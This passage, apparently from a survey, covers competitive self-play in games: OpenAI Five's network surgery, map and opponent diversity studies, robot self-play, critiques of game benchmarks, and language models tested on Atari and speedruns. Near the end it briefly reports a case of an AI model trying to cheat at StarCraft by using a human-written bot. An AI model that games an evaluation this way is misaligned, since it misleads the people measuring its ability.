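The experiment covered only early training, and all the ratings came from matches between the same five heroes. It is fair evidence that practising more heroes slows learning only a little, but it did not test how well the agent played the other 75, or how it would play a hero it had never practised. Single runs can also be noisy. The agent that trained with only those five heroes should have had the easiest task, but it did badly for its first 4,000 versions, which Berner and colleagues attributed to instability in that run.

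Updates to Dota 2 raised a similar problem, because each one changed the game under an agent that had already trained for months. OpenAI's answer was "surgery", a set of techniques for altering a trained network without losing its skill. Suppose one unit in the network computes its output from two units in the layer before:

z = 2y₁ − y₂

The engineers want to add a third unit, y₃. They give it random incoming weights, so that it computes something, but set its outgoing weight to zero:

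z = 2y₁ − y₂ + 0 · y₃

The network plays exactly as before. Training can still change the zero weight, because the adjustment to it depends on y₃, which is not zero. If the incoming weights were also zero, y₃ would always be zero and neither set of weights would ever change. The same method works for new observations, such as the time until a group of monsters appears. The new input starts with a weight of zero, and training increases the weight if the input is useful.

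Some changes could not preserve the agent's behavior exactly. When the team doubled the network's memory from 2,048 to 4,096 units, the new units could not be active without affecting the agent's play, because the memory feeds back into itself. The team gave them small random weights, choosing the largest that did not noticeably lower the agent's rating. After each change, they kept the network fixed for several hours while the training system's running averages and the mix of matches settled. They also had to convert every stored past copy of the agent, since a damaged copy would have been a weak opponent for the rest of the project.

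Surgery let OpenAI keep training the same agent when it moved to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match with the world champions. To check how surgery had affected the agent's skill, the team then trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game. Rerun took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, about 20% of the original's computation, and won over 98% of its games against the original. Retraining from scratch after each of the roughly twenty surgeries would have taken about 40 months, while the whole project lasted ten.

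Rerun's strength suggests that an agent carried through many changes can get stuck below the level that a fresh one reaches. But Rerun also used settings that the team had spent ten months finding, which may explain part of its advantage. The sensible plan is to use surgery while the game and code are still changing, then train one agent from scratch once they have settled.

### New maps and new opponents

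Surgery keeps an agent up to date by training it further. A harder test is whether an agent can handle something new without more training. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, using a simple two-a-side version of Capture the Flag on a grid. They trained agents on between 1 and 10,000 maps, then played them against one another on a map they had all trained on and on 100 maps none had seen.

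| Maps in training | Elo rating on the familiar map | Elo rating on new maps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 604 | 258 |
| 10 | 882 | 773 |
| 100 | 1245 | 1248 |
| 1,000 | 1142 | 1349 |
| 10,000 | 1124 | 1369 |

On new maps, agents trained on 10,000 maps were rated more than 1,100 points higher than agents trained on one, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 99.8%. Most of the benefit came from the first 100 maps. More surprisingly, agents trained on only one map were the weakest even on that map. McKee and colleagues suggest that a single large map can be hard to learn because flags are rarely captured, whereas a varied set may include easier maps to start on. Agents trained on more than 100 maps were somewhat weaker on the familiar map than those trained on 100.

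In a second experiment, the maps stayed the same and the number of training partners varied. Agents that trained only with copies of themselves reached a rating of 751, and those from groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16 reached 936, 1042, 1123 and 1145. These ratings come from the agents' training map, so they show that agents from larger groups play better on that map, but not whether they play better on new ones. Group size made no difference in two of the study's other games, which involved harvesting apples and avoiding collisions.

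In Gavin and Bronz's drone simulation, pursuers trained only against a scripted evader caught it in 65% of episodes. Against the best learned evader, they caught it in 3.5% and crashed in most of the rest. Pursuers trained against a prioritised pool of opponents caught every evader they met in at least 77% of episodes. Experimenters should therefore hold back some maps and some opponents from training, because success on new maps is weak evidence of success against new opponents, and vice versa.

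The usual Atari experiment cannot detect these failures because it trains and tests an agent on the same levels. Agents that scored well in Kangaroo, for example, did worse when researchers moved the ladders. Generalising is easier for a Go program because the board and rules never change. It only has to handle new positions, and search helps with that, although KataGo's defeats show that it still misplays some kinds of position. Neither kind of agent is useful in another game. AlphaZero's training method worked for Go, chess and shogi, but its designers had to train a separate network for each.

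### From games to robots

Berner and colleagues expect their method to work in any continuous zero-sum contest between two teams, if a simulator can run hundreds of thousands of copies at once. Robotics is a natural place to try it, because physics simulators are good and a simulated fall does no damage.

OpenAI trained its Dota 2 agent on Rapid, a platform for spreading reinforcement learning over thousands of processors, and used Rapid to train a robot hand to handle objects. The Dota 2 project also borrowed an idea from robotics. Robot researchers randomly vary a simulator's physics so that the real world looks to the robot like one more variation. OpenAI similarly varied the heroes' starting health, speed and gold to prepare the agent for strategies it had not met. The robot hand had no opponent, so its success is evidence that the training platform carries over beyond the game, but not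 that self-play does.

Three projects from 2026 use competitive self-play. In one, Gavin and Bronz trained their drones for about five and a half hours on a single consumer graphics processor. They measured catch rates only in simulation, over 10,000 episodes per pairing. The simulated arena had no obstacles, and the drones always knew the others' exact positions.

Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStriker*, trained humanoid robots to box. A humanoid that explores by moving its 29 joints at random falls down long before it lands a punch, so they built up to the contest in stages:

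1. A network learned to copy about 30 minutes of recorded movements by professional boxers.
2. A second network compressed those movements into a code of 32 numbers. Any code produces a plausible boxing movement, so choosing codes at random is much safer than choosing joint positions at random.
3. The agent learned to hit an opponent that stood still.
4. Two agents then fought each other, choosing codes instead of joint positions. Each trained against a mixture of its opponent's current and average past behaviour.

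A bout ended when any part of a robot other than its feet touched the ground. Yin and colleagues trained versions of the system with parts removed, and the table gives the full system's win rate against each one over more than 80,000 simulated bouts.

| Opponent | Win rate of the full system |
|---|---|
| Trained against a random choice of past opponents | 69% |
| Trained against the latest opponent only | 76% |
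| Trained against one fixed opponent | 84% |
| Stopped after learning to hit a still target | 95% |
| Self-play with direct control of the joints | 100% |
| The same, with a reward for human-like movement | 93% |

Choosing opponents well helped, but giving the agent sensible movements to choose from helped more. Similarly, agents on large maps had to find their opponents before they could learn tactics. Part of the difference comes from balance, since a robot that trips loses the bout.

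Yin and colleagues also ran their agents on two real robots. The robots stayed upright and exchanged blows, but the researchers did not measure their win rate. A motion-capture system gave each robot the other's position, so this project, like the drone work, leaves out hidden information, one of the main difficulties of Dota 2 and StarCraft II.

The third project is a robot model, S1, that plays football. In Takahashi (2026), *Skild AI teaches S1 robot to play soccer*, the company Skild AI says it trained S1 in simulation against earlier versions of itself, with scoring as the only objective. S1 reportedly learned to dribble, shield the ball, tackle and get up after a fall, and showed early signs of passing in games with four players. This is much weaker evidence than the other two projects provide, because it consists of a company's descriptions of behaviour rather than measurements.

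### What Dota 2 taught about learning

The argument for using competitive video games, despite the computation they require, is that they resemble real problems more closely than Atari games or Go do. Berner and colleagues argue that long tasks, partial information and huge numbers of possible actions will matter more as AI systems take on harder work.

The project also produced findings that an easier game might not have. Early on, each machine played a whole match before sending its data for training. A match could take two hours, so the network had changed thousands of times by the time the data arrived, and the resulting updates were often useless or harmful. The team switched to sending half-minute segments. In tests, data only eight network versions old, a matter of minutes, still slowed learning significantly. Using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning,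 and using it about eight times could prevent the agent from becoming competent.

When each update used a batch of data eight times as large, an agent reached a given rating about 2.5 times as fast but used roughly three times the total computation. All these tests covered about a week of early training and used one algorithm, PPO. Other teams can use the settings as starting points rather than copying them exactly.

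Castro gives a reason for such caution. One method appeared to beat Rainbow on Atari with limited practice, until other researchers tuned Rainbow properly and found it much stronger. An algorithm can therefore look better only because it was tuned more carefully. He adds that reinforcement learning has a growing number of real uses, but that most, if not all, needed a team of specialists. Methods that only their inventors can transfer have carried over in a limited way.

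### Two objections to games

Chollet (2019) makes the best-known objection to treating wins as evidence of intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and amount of practice. By this definition, skill in a game that the designers know in advance is poor evidence, because they can produce it with built-in knowledge or with the unlimited practice a video game allows. Chollet cites OpenAI Five as a system that remains brittle, and argues that superhuman play in chess, football or any e-sport brings general AI no closer.

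The Quake agents illustrate his point. After each had played about four years of matches, they still had weaknesses on a fixed map that two testers learned to exploit in six hours. The objection applies to Atari and Go as much as to Dota 2, so it isn't a reason to prefer any one of them.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) agrees with Chollet that learning new skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. Castro defends Atari on the more practical ground that a testbed can be useful without measuring intelligence. Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues (2026) add in *SpeedrunBench* that techniques from game-playing programs have been useful elsewhere in AI research. That is evidence against the claim that winning at games teaches nothing, but not against Chollet's narrower claim that a win does not show general ability.

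The other objection is that nobody can check a result from one enormous run. OpenAI changed its agent's settings by hand during training, keeping some changes and reversing others. Before a tournament in August 2018, the team repeatedly adjusted the learning rate under time pressure, and the agent lost both of its games. Berner and colleagues advise great caution with their computation figure, which counts only the machines that updated the network. Those machines accounted for about 30% of the cost of training.

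Rerun partly addresses this objection because it reached the same skill with only four planned changes of settings. But the same team ran it, and only once, using 1,024 graphics processors and 51,200 processor cores, which few outsiders could match.

Simulators that need little compute are a better solution. McKee and colleagues built their games with an open-source engine and could train nine or ten separate groups of agents for most settings. Yin and colleagues trained on a single consumer graphics processor and reported the variation across five random starts. The fast Generals.io simulator made similar repeats possible. With repeated runs, researchers can estimate how much a result depends on luck, which OpenAI could not do, but they cannot establish whether the findings hold in a game as large as Dota 2.

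### General-purpose models as players

Chollet's definition favours a system that can play a game it has not practised. Language models that also accept images come closer to doing this than any agent trained on one game, and researchers now test them on games.

In *AtariBench*, Fu, Huo and colleagues (2026) gave such models the rules of 20 Atari games and let each play for 30 seconds at a time. The model receives recent frames and replies with one to ten actions, each lasting a tenth of a second. The game pauses until the model replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 did best among the models, and nearly all did better than random play. But specialist agents trained with PPO, which were available for 16 of the games, came first in 14 of them.

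Short quizzes about game frames helped locate the problem. The models correctly answered 61% to 100% of questions about what was on the screen, but only 47% to 74% of questions about which way something was moving. More reasoning did not reliably help. In Breakout, one model chose to do nothing on almost half of its later turns when it received its entire history, compared with fewer than 1% when it received a short summary of recent events. Stronger models were available by the time *AtariBench* appeared, so the scores don't show the limit of what such models can do.

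The task in *SpeedrunBench* is different: to finish a game or level as fast as possible. Fujinuma and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, on nine games and compared them with human world records. The best runs on a level of SuperTux, an open-source game similar to Super Mario, took 18% longer than the record. In Pokémon, three models reached the first goal, and the fastest, Opus 5, took about four times as long as the record holder.

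In some tests, the models wrote out a complete sequence of button presses, watched the result and revised it, usually 200 times. Given a slow run that worked, all seven models ended within 12% of its time. When they started from nothing, five of six found runs about four to five times faster. Like OpenAI Five after the many changes made to it during training, the models improved on an existing solution but did worse than when they started from scratch.

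Neither benchmark includes an opponent that learns, and *AtariBench* removes time pressure by pausing the game. In the Atari game Assault, an enemy shot can hit the player a fifth of a second after it appears, so without the pause, a model that needs seconds to reply would lose to shots it had not yet seen.

Evidence from competitive real-time games is scarce. Lane (2026), in *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft*, reports that GPT-6 Astra tried to gain an advantage by taking a human-written bot. Winning that way would measure the bot's play rather than the model's. The League of Legends match that Elon Musk proposed for Grok 5 would be a proper test. TweakTown's *Elon Musk challenges the best League of Legends team to vs Grok* reports that the six-time world champions T1 accepted the challenge, but there is no sign yet that the match took place. An easier test is already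 possible on the Generals.io ladder, where play would continue while a model thinks and the model would earn a rating against thousands of people.
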